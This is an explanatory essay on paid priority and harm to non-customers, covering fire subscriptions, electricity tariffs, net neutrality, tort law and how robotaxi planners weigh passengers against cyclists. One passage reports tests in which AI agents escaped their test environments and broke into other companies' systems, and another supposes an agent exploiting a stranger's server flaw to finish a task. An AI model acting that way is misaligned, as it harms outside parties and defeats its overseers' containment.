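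California responded by regulating private fire crews' use of public water, but left their business legal. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes AB 1075, a bill that requires the state's emergency office, Cal OES, to write rules on hydrants. Private crews may not connect to public water during a fire unless the authority in charge approves, and their equipment must stop water flowing back into the system. The bill passed the Assembly 75 to 2, with no opposition on file, and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cal OES (2025). A 2018 law already required private crews to coordinate with public commanders and banned them from using sirens. Much of the public anger was about rich people buying protection, but the new law addressed the risk this could pose to others.

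### Paying to keep the lights on

Electricity companies also have to ration a shared supply, but selling priority causes much less trouble there. Some tariffs give a factory cheaper power if it agrees to be among the first customers cut off in a shortage. In *Priority Service* (1987), Chao and Wilson worked out how a company could offer all its customers a menu of such contracts, charging more for more reliable supply.

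Suppose a power company has ten customers, but on one evening in ten it can supply only five. Five are restaurants, which would each lose $60 in an evening without power, and five are households, which would each lose $10. If the company chooses whom to cut off by lottery, each customer has a 50% chance of a blackout on those evenings. Over ten evenings, a restaurant expects to lose $30 and a household $5.

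The company could instead sell a guarantee. In Chao and Wilson's model, its price should equal the expected market price of the same power. On the bad evening, only the restaurants would buy power at an extra charge between $10 and $60. If that charge is $30, and there is no extra charge on the other nine evenings, the guarantee costs $30 for all ten evenings. Restaurants buy it to avoid a $60 loss, but households don't because they would lose only $10 without it.

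The company collects $150 from the five restaurants. It can either keep this or refund it equally, at $15 per customer.

| Average result over ten evenings | Lottery | Guarantee, no refund | Guarantee with refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each restaurant | Loses $30 | Pays $30 | Pays $15 after refund |
| Each household | Loses $5 | Loses $10 | Gains $5 after refund |
| Total damage from blackouts | $175 | $50 | $50 |

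The guarantee prevents $125 of damage with or without the refund, but everyone benefits only if the company pays the refund. Without it, the households are worse off than under the lottery, the restaurants are no better off and the company takes all the gain. Chao and Wilson found that this result is general, with every customer better off under priority service than under random rationing if the company refunds the excess revenue equally. They also found that a few priority classes capture most of the gain, so the company doesn't need a separate price for each customer.

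The example works partly because the households lose so little. They only move back in a queue, and they know about it beforehand and get something in return. In the mayor's view, Cranick had also turned down a guarantee, but he got no discount and stood to lose his home. The model measures the importance of electricity by what people will pay, so a poor man who depends on a breathing machine at home could end up behind a restaurant. Losing power would be just as dangerous for him whatever the reason.

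### Internet fast lanes

People have argued over paid priority on the internet for more than a decade. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned broadband companies from blocking lawful traffic, slowing it down or engaging in "paid prioritization". *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (FCC, 2015) defines paid prioritization as favouring some traffic in return for something from a third party, or to benefit an affiliated business.

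Under the FCC's net neutrality rules, a video site, for example, could not pay a broadband company to deliver its films ahead of a rival's. A household could still buy a faster connection for itself. The FCC could make exceptions only for arrangements that significantly benefited the public. Its chairman, Tom Wheeler, said the ban on paid priority would keep fast lanes from dividing the internet into "haves" and "have nots", as Connecticut Public's *FCC Publishes Full Text Of Net Neutrality Rules* (2015) reported.

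The federal ban no longer exists. The FCC repealed it in 2018 and restored it in 2024, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck down the new version on 2 January 2025 in *In re MCP No. 185*. The case depended on whether broadband is a "telecommunications service", which sends information of the user's choosing without changing it, or an "information service", which offers a way to retrieve, store or process information. Only a telecommunications service makes its provider a common carrier, and the court ruled that broadband is an information service. Judges in Washington had upheld both of the FCC's earlier positions because they had to defer to any reasonable reading of the law by the agency, but the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024.

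The Sixth Circuit began its opinion by quoting Congress's view that the internet had flourished with "a minimum of government regulation". That view fits the critics' argument about incentives to build networks, but the court was interpreting a statute and didn't decide whether paid priority is fair.

Several states have their own net neutrality laws. California's 2018 law bans blocking, throttling and third-party paid priority, and in 2022 another federal appeals court let the state keep enforcing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). ETCentric's *California Backs Net Neutrality, Despite Recent Court Reversal* lists similar laws in Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, Vermont, Oregon and Washington.

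The Trump administration has since tried to use federal money to weaken these laws. States that accept grants from a broadband programme must agree to stop enforcing net neutrality. In November 2026 California accepted $1.4 billion to connect 270,000 people, but it challenged that condition and stood by its law (Johnson, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, 2026).

Paid internet fast lanes make most non-payers wait slightly longer, and only when the network is busy. People dislike this even when nobody is in danger. One likely reason is that a broadband company controls the only route to its subscribers, so a new website can't use another network to avoid the queue. Those subscribers have also already paid for their connections and may not know why one site works better than another.

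### A fire department's data plan

Some campaigners think fast lanes could be dangerous. In September they warned that internet companies could slow down emergency crews if California gave up its law, as Johnson reported in *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband* (2026). Something similar had already happened, although it involved a different kind of priority.

In July 2018 the Santa Clara County Fire Department sent a command vehicle to the Mendocino Complex, then the largest fire in modern California history. Commanders used it to assign and track crews, which took a lot of data. After the vehicle had used 25 gigabytes, Verizon cut its connection to 1/200 of the normal speed, according to Urgent Communications' *California county calls data throttling of firefighters ‘ridiculous’*. The department had bought an unlimited plan, but the contract allowed Verizon to slow the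 connection once data use passed a monthly limit.

The department asked Verizon to lift the restriction. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2019), a representative replied that the department would need a plan costing more than twice as much, and Verizon restored the speed only after the department upgraded. The new plan cost $99.99 a month for the first 20 gigabytes and $8 for each additional gigabyte, according to MacRumors' *Verizon Throttled California Fire Department's Data Speeds During Wildfire Response* (2018). At those prices, 100 gigabytes would cost about $740.

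In its defence, Verizon (2018) said that fire departments choose their own plans. It also said its practice was to lift data speed limits for emergency crews who asked, whatever their plan, and called its failure to do so here "a customer support mistake". Anthony Bowden, the county's fire chief, said in a court declaration that Verizon had slowed the vehicle's data connection "despite being informed" that this was hampering emergency services. Three days after its first statement, Verizon apologised and said it had removed speed limits for first responders on the West Coast and in Hawaii.

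Bowden made his declaration in a lawsuit to restore the federal net neutrality rules. Verizon said the incident had nothing to do with net neutrality, but the county's lawyer, James Williams, said in Santa Clara County's *Verizon Threatens Public Safety with Throttling* that it had everything to do with it. Verizon seems right about the ban on paid priority, since no third party had paid Verizon to favour other traffic. The limit came from the department's own plan and applied to everything the vehicle sent. Williams was making the broader point that internet companies will follow their financial interests "even at the expense of public safety", and the incident gives that some support.

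California separately barred mobile internet companies from slowing an account that a fire department or similar agency is using in an emergency. The ban starts when the agency asks and lasts until it has finished with the account or the emergency is over, according to the text on FindLaw, though reasonable network management is still allowed. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, opposed an earlier version, which it said could accidentally make access worse for emergency crews. Verizon also told legislators that it planned to give public safety accounts priority at no extra cost. Other customers may then wait longer when the network is busy, but they would be waiting for someone with a more urgent need, as in an emergency room.

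This case comes closest to a paying customer's service tier endangering third parties. The fire department was the customer whose data was slowed, but the people who could have been hurt were firefighters and local residents, who had no say in which plan the department bought. Bowden's declaration said the slowdown had a "significant impact" but did not tie it to any particular death or lost home. Still, Verizon made it harder for a fire crew to protect people when it could have fixed the problem by lifting a limit.

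### How AI companies rank their users

AI companies have sold priority almost since they began selling chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus in February 2023 at $20 a month, offering access at busy times, faster answers and earlier use of new features. Anthropic launched Claude Pro that September at the same price, with at least five times as much use as the free version and priority when traffic was high. In 2025 both companies also sold priority to businesses that build products on their models. OpenAI offered those businesses a cheaper option that, much like a factory's interruptible electricity tariff, provided a less reliable service: answers were slower, and requests were sometimes refused when computing power ran short.

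Free chatbot users may have to wait, use a weaker model, or stop for a while when they reach a limit. Such limits deny them service, though usually only temporarily, and seem to have caused far less anger than internet fast lanes. The milder reaction is reasonable as long as users are asking for a recipe or help with an essay and can try another company's chatbot.

It would be less reasonable if a small fire department's AI agent reached its limit while directing crews at a fire. The department and the people whose homes were burning would be in the same position as Santa Clara County in 2018. California's emergency rule wouldn't help them, because it covers mobile internet companies, not companies that run AI models.

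## What does the law owe people harmed by a service they never bought?

People living near the Mendocino Complex fire had no contract with Verizon. In the nineteenth century, that alone could have defeated a claim for damages, because courts often held that a business owed care only to those it had dealt with. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court refused damages to a man hurt when the mail coach he was on broke down, because the coach's supplier had made its contract with someone else. Tort law, which decides when people must pay for harm they cause, now usually requires a business to take reasonable care not to injure people, whether or not they are customers. But it rarely requires a business to help strangers, and businesses often owe less in damages when the person they injure is poorer.

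### A weak wheel and a loose drive shaft

Donald MacPherson fell out of his Buick when one of its wheels collapsed. The wood in the wheel was defective, and a reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) rejected this argument on behalf of New York's highest court, pointing out that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly wouldn't use the car.

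Cardozo started from an older case in which a seller who mislabeled a poison had to compensate a customer who had bought it from a druggist. New York courts had since applied the same principle to a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. Cardozo held that if a manufacturer knows its product will probably endanger people if carelessly made, and that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it, it owes those people care "irrespective of contract". The duty comes from the foreseeable danger, so it doesn't depend on the price.

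Chief Judge Bartlett dissented, arguing that this went further than any earlier New York decision. Buick had bought 80,000 wheels from the same reputable supplier without finding one made of defective wood. The majority replied that a company selling finished cars had to run simple tests on the parts.

MacPherson had paid a dealer for his car, but Anna Waters had bought nothing from the company she sued. In April 1962, Sandra Elmore was driving a nearly new Rambler station wagon in California when a witness saw sparks underneath it. The car swerved across the road and hit Waters's vehicle. An engineer thought the drive shaft had come loose, which normal wear could not explain after 2,751 miles. The trial judge dismissed both women's claims, but the California Supreme Court revived them in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (Peters, 1969).

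The court held that strict liability protects bystanders too, so even a careful manufacturer must pay if a defect in its product injures them. Peters added that bystanders should, if anything, get "greater protection" than buyers, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker, but a bystander usually can't. Likewise, a robotaxi's passenger can choose which company to ride with, but a cyclist beside the car usually has no say in which company runs it. Anyone who would give the passenger more weight because she chose and paid for the service therefore has to explain why having a choice should also entitle her to more protection.

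*Elmore* doesn't settle whether a harm weight is a defect. The drive shaft in that case wasn't meant to fall off, whereas a taxi that gives its passenger a weight of 4 is working as designed. Many American courts judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Equal weights would be an obvious alternative, since they led to 10 injuries instead of 30 in the earlier example. The company could reply that equal weights make the car less safe for passengers, but it would still have to defend causing three times as many injuries.

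### Injuring strangers and failing to help them

English and American law generally does not require people to rescue strangers. A good swimmer may usually watch a stranger drown without owing the family anything, although some American states and many European countries do require easy rescues. Exceptions apply to people who caused the danger and to certain relationships, such as carrier and passenger. A taxi company may therefore have to get help for a passenger who collapses in the car, but not for a pedestrian who collapses as the car passes.

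Cardozo applied this distinction to a fire in *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928). A water company had promised a city that it would supply the fire hydrants, but it failed to provide enough pressure and a warehouse burned. Cardozo held that the company owed the warehouse's owner nothing because it had only failed to provide a benefit. Residents suing Verizon for slowing the fire department's connection would have faced much the same argument, though California courts don't have to follow New York's.

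A person who refuses help can still be liable for pushing someone into danger. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a boat moored without permission at a private dock on Lake Champlain during a storm. The dock owner's representative untied it, and it drifted ashore and was damaged. Vermont's highest court held the dock owner liable. In a Minnesota case, hosts were held liable for making a visitor leave when he was too ill to travel safely. Neither result depended on whether anyone had paid for shelter.

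If a robotaxi fails to brake for a cyclist, the company can't argue that it had no duty to rescue her, because it put the car on the road. Cases involving digital agents can be harder. An agent that notices a security flaw in a stranger's server and doesn't report it has probably only failed to help, but if it uses the flaw to finish a customer's task, it has caused the harm itself.

The law already lets payment influence who gets help. South Fulton's firefighters, for example, let Gene Cranick's house burn because he hadn't paid for fire service. The law gives much less support to using payment to decide who may be harmed.

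### When a bus brakes for someone outside

The strongest legal support for putting customers first is that carriers owe their passengers more than ordinary care. According to the Louisiana Court of Appeal (1971), a public carrier owes its passengers the highest degree of care, and if one is injured, the carrier has to show that it was not negligent. A carrier usually owes a cyclist only ordinary care, and an injured cyclist has to prove negligence. A robotaxi company might argue that this difference requires it to weigh harm to passengers more heavily than harm to others.

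Courts have tested that argument for about a century in bus and streetcar cases, because a driver who brakes for someone outside can throw passengers to the floor. In a 1951 case before the Louisiana Court of Appeal, a bus driver braked hard and swerved slightly when a pedestrian darted in front of the bus. The court agreed that he had not been negligent. It said carriers could rely on the emergency doctrine, which judges people facing sudden danger by what a sensible person would have done in the same situation.

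Other courts have reached similar results. In the case of a passenger who fell from her seat when her bus stopped to avoid a collision, Judge Banks held that the jury could not infer negligence from the stop alone. Burges Salmon (2014), a British law firm, describes a case in which an emergency stop left an upper-deck passenger with severe head injuries. The court found that the driver had acted reasonably and was not at fault.

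The Ohio Court of Appeals (1930) considered a bus that had stopped suddenly for a man who ran into its path. The trial judge had told the jury that the company owed its passengers the highest care. The appeals court thought this imposed "too great a burden" because the judge had left out the surrounding circumstances, which surely included the man in the road. In *D. C. Transit System, Inc. v. Carney*, where a car had cut in a few feet ahead of a bus, the court described the duty to passengers as the care that a skilled and prudent driver would take given the hazards. Another American court said outright that a bus driver shouldn't hit a car to avoid a sudden stop.

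Passengers injured by sudden stops sometimes win. In a streetcar case published by the Arkansas Courts, the motorman said he had stopped suddenly to avoid a car. The court let the jury decide whether there had been an emergency and whether he had stopped recklessly, and it upheld a verdict for the injured passenger. *Wichita Transp. Corp. v. Braly* held that a sudden, violent stop was enough to establish a passenger's case unless the company could explain it. The bus had been following a car that stopped for a pedestrian, and the company argued that its driver had braked as smoothly as he could.

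The higher duty therefore affects how a carrier drives before and during an emergency. It may require better brakes, more distance from the car in front or a gentler stop. No court in these cases required a driver to hit somebody outside the vehicle to spare a passenger. The courts also didn't decide what happens to a driver who does, because each driver had tried to avoid the collision. The injured outsider would have an ordinary negligence claim, which traffic statutes might strengthen.

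In the earlier taxi example, swerving is three times as likely to injure the cyclist as braking is to injure the passenger. Braking looks like the reasonable choice, and the passenger would probably lose if she sued over it. If the two risks were nearly equal, a court might accept either choice, and a carrier's higher duty to its passengers could then be a reason to swerve. But that duty wouldn't justify favouring premium passengers over others, because carriers owe it to everyone on board.

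The emergency doctrine would also help a robotaxi company less than it would help a bus driver, because engineers decide long before any emergency how much weight the software gives to a harm.

### Saving a ship at the dock's expense

On 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By the time unloading finished, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and no tug could tow the ship away. The crew kept it tied up, replacing each rope that broke, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 in damage. O'Brien (1910), in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.*, agreed that the crew had acted prudently but held that the shipowner must pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock.

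If the ropes had broken and the ship had drifted into another dock without anyone's negligence, the owner would have owed nothing. O'Brien compared the crew to a starving man, who may be morally free to take food but should pay for it once he can. This rule, which lawyers call private necessity, allows someone to damage another person's property to prevent a more serious loss but requires them to pay for the damage.

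Judge Lewis dissented, arguing that a dock owner who lets ships moor for business accepts the risk of storms, and that a crew who had taken proper care should owe nothing. He also found it odd that replacing the ropes could make the ship's owner liable when using stronger ropes from the start would not have. But the dock owner gained nothing from the crew's decision, and it seems fairer for the business that saved its ship to bear the cost.

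A robotaxi could similarly drive through a garden fence to avoid a truck, provided the company paid for the fence. The duty to pay also gives the company a reason to count the stranger's loss. Suppose leaving the dock would have cost the shipowner $10,000 in expected damage, while staying meant paying $500 for damage to the dock. The owner would do better to stay. If leaving would have cost only $300, the owner would do better to leave. An owner who didn't have to pay for the dock would stay in both cases, and in the second would destroy $500 of somebody else's property to save $300 of its own.

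Private necessity is the closest the law comes to letting a business protect itself by damaging a stranger's property, but it wouldn't justify giving less weight to harm to people who don't pay. The defense depends on how much loss the action prevents, and the dock owner gets the full $500 whether or not he is a customer.

The case also concerned only property. In 1884 English judges rejected necessity as a defence for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy for food. A promise to pay afterwards is a much weaker reason for letting a car endanger a cyclist, because money can't restore her life the way it can replace a few planks.

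### Who answers for an agent's actions?

A courier who runs a red light because his boss told him to is still liable to the cyclist he hits, and the boss is usually liable too. Riedl and Desai state the general rule that a principal's authority never supersedes the law. That rule would also limit any duty of loyalty that legislators gave to AI agents. They point out that a human agent who misbehaves may have to pay damages or go to prison, but a software agent can't do either. The legal threat therefore has to fall on the people who use, run or develop the agent.

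Agency law already makes principals accept some losses along with the gains. A company that gives an employee an impressive title may have to honour a contract he signs, even if it privately told him not to. An agent who conceals that he is buying for someone else can be personally liable for the price. Riedl and Desai argue that, without such rules, few people would risk doing business through agents. These rules protect people who make deals with agents, so someone harmed without making a deal, such as an injured cyclist, needs tort law instead.

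In August 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit had to decide who is acting when an AI agent visits a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon. Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's agents were not welcome, and Perplexity chose not to make the assistant identify itself. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and won a temporary order barring the assistant from its site.

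The Ninth Circuit lifted that order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally enters a computer without authorization, and the court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The court therefore concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers, and that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity.

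The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity doesn't free AI companies from responsibility for their agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the ruling was preliminary, and that an agent with more autonomy, or one that contacts a website directly from the company's servers, might lead to a different result. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid tort claims. A third party could still argue that the user gave careless instructions, or that the company built an unsafe agent.

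Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks what the ruling means for users, since it treats them as the ones who accessed the site. He also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As he understands it, RMG gave ticket brokers software to grab scarce concert tickets and helped them avoid being blocked. He suggests that courts may still hold a software provider responsible if it does enough to help its users. That could matter to people who keep losing restaurant tables to someone else's booking agent, although losing a table is not by itself a legal wrong.

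The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, welcomed the decision as a win for users' control over their own information in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. In September the court left its ruling in place, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed a new complaint that relies on contract law, and blocked Meta's Muse assistant from its site for breaching the conditions that Amazon's customers accept, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). A cyclist, unlike Amazon, can't set conditions for a robotaxi or shut it out for breaking them.

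Responsibility is less clear when nobody chose the harmful action. In tests that came to light in July 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that this probably didn't violate the hacking law, partly because the law requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. A victim could instead sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent, and argue that the developer didn't take reasonable care to contain its agents. But she would have to show what went wrong inside a system that only the developer could inspect.

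### Who can claim under the EU's new directive?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some of these claims easier. It covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas American courts have disagreed about whether software is one. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

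Any individual who suffers damage that the directive covers may claim compensation for a defective product, whether or not they bought or used it. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use professionally, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and property used only for work. A company cannot escape this liability through its terms of service.

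| Who is harmed | Possible claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A cyclist whom a defective robotaxi injures | Yes, for her injuries and damage to a bicycle she doesn't use only for work |
| Someone whose family photographs a neighbour's defective agent deletes | Yes, for the lost data |
| A company whose website an agent floods with queries | No, because only natural persons can claim |
| A diner who loses a table to a faster booking agent | No, because missing dinner is not one of the listed kinds of damage |

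The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's introductory text, courts should consider what the public at large may expect, and the public includes people outside the car. A robotaxi company would therefore struggle to defend a harm weight just by showing that its passengers wanted it. But the directive doesn't mention harm weights, and a court would still have to decide how much protection people outside the car are entitled to.

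Claimants should also find it easier to get evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. This should help the cyclist if her claim depends on software settings that only the company can see.

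### The price of injuring a poorer person

The damages a company owes after a successful claim vary by victim. Courts commonly award damages for medical care, pain and lost earnings, and the directive leaves the calculation to national law. Damages for lost earnings depend on what the victim would probably have earned without the injury.

In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi must steer towards one of two cyclists, a cleaner who earns $30,000 a year or a surgeon who earns $150,000. Either collision would cause the same injury and stop the victim from working for 20 years. The example ignores interest, tax and pay rises, and assumes that medical care and pain come to $400,000 for either victim. Steering towards the cleaner is more likely to cause a collision than steering towards the surgeon.

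| | Cleaner | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings | $600,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Medical care and pain | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Total damages | $1,000,000 | $3,400,000 |
| Risk of injury if the taxi steers towards them | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected damages | $3,000 | $3,400 |

A taxi that minimised the company's expected damages would steer towards the cleaner rather than the surgeon. Over 10,000 such events, it would injure 30 cleaners instead of 10 surgeons and save the company $4 million. In effect, it would give harm to a surgeon 3.4 times the weight of harm to a cleaner, even if nobody had programmed that ratio. Harm to retired people would also get a low weight, because they may have no earnings to lose.

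Having a high income isn't the same as paying for the service, and neither cyclist needs to be a customer. But people with higher incomes can more easily afford premium plans, so a company that tries to reduce its legal bills may end up favouring many of the same people as a company that puts paying customers first.

Defenders of earnings-based damages reply that compensation is meant to put victims back where they would have been without the injury. The surgeon's family has lost more income than the cleaner's, so an equal award would leave more of its loss uncovered. This is a good reason to pay the surgeon more after an accident, but it doesn't make the cleaner's broken spine less serious when the car is choosing where to steer.

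Another reply is that drivers seldom know what the people around them earn. Human drivers have to decide how careful to be based on the injuries they might cause to anyone, so differences in damages largely average out. But the averages still vary by neighbourhood, and a company could save money by testing a riskier version of its software where people earn less, without needing to identify individual cyclists.

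Courts could also award punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, against a company that deliberately steered towards poorer people. A large enough award would wipe out the $4 million saving. But the company would consider that risk only if it expected someone to discover what its software was doing.

Since 2020, California has barred courts from reducing lost-earnings awards on the basis of race, ethnicity or gender, but courts can still consider a victim's actual income. A simpler remedy would leave compensation rules unchanged and forbid companies to use expected damages when deciding whom to endanger. The US Department of Transportation already separates safety decisions from compensation. When it assesses safety rules, it gives preventing a cleaner's death the same value as preventing a surgeon's.

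## How do self-driving cars weigh passengers against people outside?

In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that if a self-driving Mercedes could save either its passengers or a pedestrian, it should "save the one in the car". Morris (2016) reported the remark in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* and later added the company's response. Mercedes said that von Hugo had been misquoted, that neither programmers nor cars were "entitled to weigh the value of human lives", and that in Germany and some other countries it could not legally favour one life over another.

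Von Hugo thought crashes were too chaotic to predict, so a car should protect the people it has most control over. If it hits a wall to spare a pedestrian, it may hurt its passengers and then bounce into the pedestrian anyway. His reasoning had nothing to do with payment. It is an argument about probabilities, which the harm-weight rule already includes. If a car has a 90% chance of saving its passenger and a 50% chance of saving a pedestrian, equal weights favour the passenger. But a passenger has a seat belt, airbags and a steel frame, so the pedestrian is often in more danger, and then equal weights favour the pedestrian. A company needs a higher passenger weight only if it wants to protect passengers even when equal weights would favour the pedestrian.

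### How a planner scores a path

A self-driving car's motion planner, the software that decides where the car goes next, generates many possible paths, scores each one and picks the best. It repeats this as the car moves. Companies rarely publish their scoring rules, but Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, released the code for a planner they designed to share risk fairly.

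For each path, the planner estimates a risk for every road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts where other people are likely to go, which gives the probability. Harm runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible injury, and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change each person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, the change is

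$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B\,v_{\text{rel}}}{m_A+m_B}$$

where $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed of one relative to the other, which depends on how fast each is moving and the angle between their paths. If a 2,000 kg taxi travelling at 30 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, her speed changes by 28.7 km/h and the taxi's by only 1.3 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to convert these changes into a probability of serious injury, with separate calculations for people in vehicles and people outside them. The cyclist's risk therefore comes out much higher than the passenger's, although the planner gives them the same weight. It leaves out age, gender and damage to property, and has no term for payment.

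The planner also sets a maximum acceptable risk. In one of the paper's examples, a car stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the limit. For each path within the limit, the planner adds up scores for risk, lost time and discomfort, then chooses the path with the lowest total. If every path exceeds the limit, it scores them on risk alone.

### Four ways to share out risk

The cost of risk has four parts, each based on a different ethical principle:

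- The Bayes principle counts the average risk to everyone.
- The equality principle counts the differences between people's risks.
- The maximin principle counts the worst injury that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility principle subtracts some of the risk to people who helped to create the danger.

In symbols,

$$J_{\text{Risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

where each $J$ is the cost under one principle and each $w$ says how much that principle matters. These weights apply to principles, whereas a harm weight applies to a person.

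The principles can conflict. Suppose a taxi has two possible paths, any injury would be equally serious, and nobody is responsible for the danger. The maximin and responsibility principles then make no difference. If the other two principles have equal weight, the scores are as follows.

| Per 1,000 events | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the passenger | 4 | 2.5 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0 | 2.5 |
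| Average risk | 2 | 2.5 |
| Difference in risk | 4 | 0 |
| Total cost | 6 | 2.5 |

The planner chooses path B. Over 10,000 such events, path A would injure 40 passengers, while path B would injure 25 passengers and 25 cyclists. Applying the equality principle moves danger from the taxi's customers to people outside it and causes ten more injuries, even though the formula treats everyone alike. A company could defend path B as fair without mentioning that its customers benefit.

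Under the responsibility principle, Geisslinger and colleagues would assign a little responsibility to everyone in a motor vehicle, however well it is driven, because heavy vehicles cause most of the danger on the road. A passenger's risk would then count for slightly less than a cyclist's. They would also discount the risk to a pedestrian who steps out illegally, though never to zero. They concede that software can't easily tell a careless pedestrian from one running for his life.

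The researchers tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a "selfish" version that considered only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. In the 100 riskiest moments for each group, the ethical planner's car faced about as much risk as the selfish one's, while other road users faced much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In actual crashes, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar amounts of harm under the ethical and selfish planners, possibly because there were few crashes to compare. The simulated road users never reacted to the car, so the simulations did not test the responsibility principle.

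Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in these tests but did not recommend that setting. They suggest that countries, or even individuals, might want different weights, but also that the choice should come from a consensus of all road users. These ideas conflict if passengers can choose weights that favour themselves, because cyclists would then bear the risk of a setting they had no part in choosing.

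In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected that the planner used some ethical principles out of context and that these principles could contradict one another. TUM, the Munich university where researchers developed the planner, said it would test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* tested a later planner with three settings in 683 simulated scenarios. An egoistic car minimised its own risk, an altruistic car minimised everyone else's, and a collective car gave the two equal weight. Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car faced 7% to 9% more risk and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8% to 22%. The altruistic car did worst overall because it put itself in much more danger without consistently making others safer than the collective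 car did.

These percentages have different baselines, so they can't simply be subtracted from each other. The measure was also a risk score based on collision energy, not a count of injuries. Still, the results suggest that passengers would give up fairly little safety if a car counted everyone equally.

### What do the rules forbid?

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government published rules for automated driving. The ninth rule prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It adds that people who help create traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". A pedestrian on the pavement is clearly uninvolved, a driver in the next lane is involved, and a cyclist is somewhere in between. A robotaxi passenger is involved because she ordered the ride, so under this rule her purchase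 is, if anything, a reason for her to bear more of the risk.

The commission's rules were only advice, but in 2021 Germany put some of them into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act. The section requires a self-driving car to have a system that avoids and reduces harm and puts human life above property and animals. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weight the lives by personal characteristics. The Act left out the commission's sentence about uninvolved people. It also doesn't specify whether a car may steer towards one person to save five, a question the commission had struggled to agree on.

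A 2022 decree filled the most important gap for outsiders. If a car can avoid endangering its occupants' lives only by endangering someone else's, it may not treat the other person's protection as less important. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", after von Hugo's remark. An EU regulation from the same year sets a similar ban for fully automated vehicles and also requires them to consider how vulnerable other road users are. An outsider's life must therefore count for at least as much as a passenger's, but could count for more.

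Both rules refer to threats to life, so they don't clearly stop a company from giving extra weight to a passenger's broken wrist, or from letting its cars pass cyclists a little closer on an ordinary day. Paulo and Kirchmair argue in a recent book, recounted by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, that regulation "needs to talk to code", with instructions precise enough for software to follow and some account of probabilities. A programmer told not to subordinate outsiders still doesn't know what to do when the passenger faces a 1% risk of death and the cyclist a 2% risk of a broken leg.

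Britain's approach is broader. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, proposes ten safety principles that ministers would have to consider when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. Under the sixth, self-driving vehicles should make roads safer for all, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under the seventh, they should take particular care around vulnerable people, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Neither principle expressly bans favouring occupants or ranking people by personal traits.

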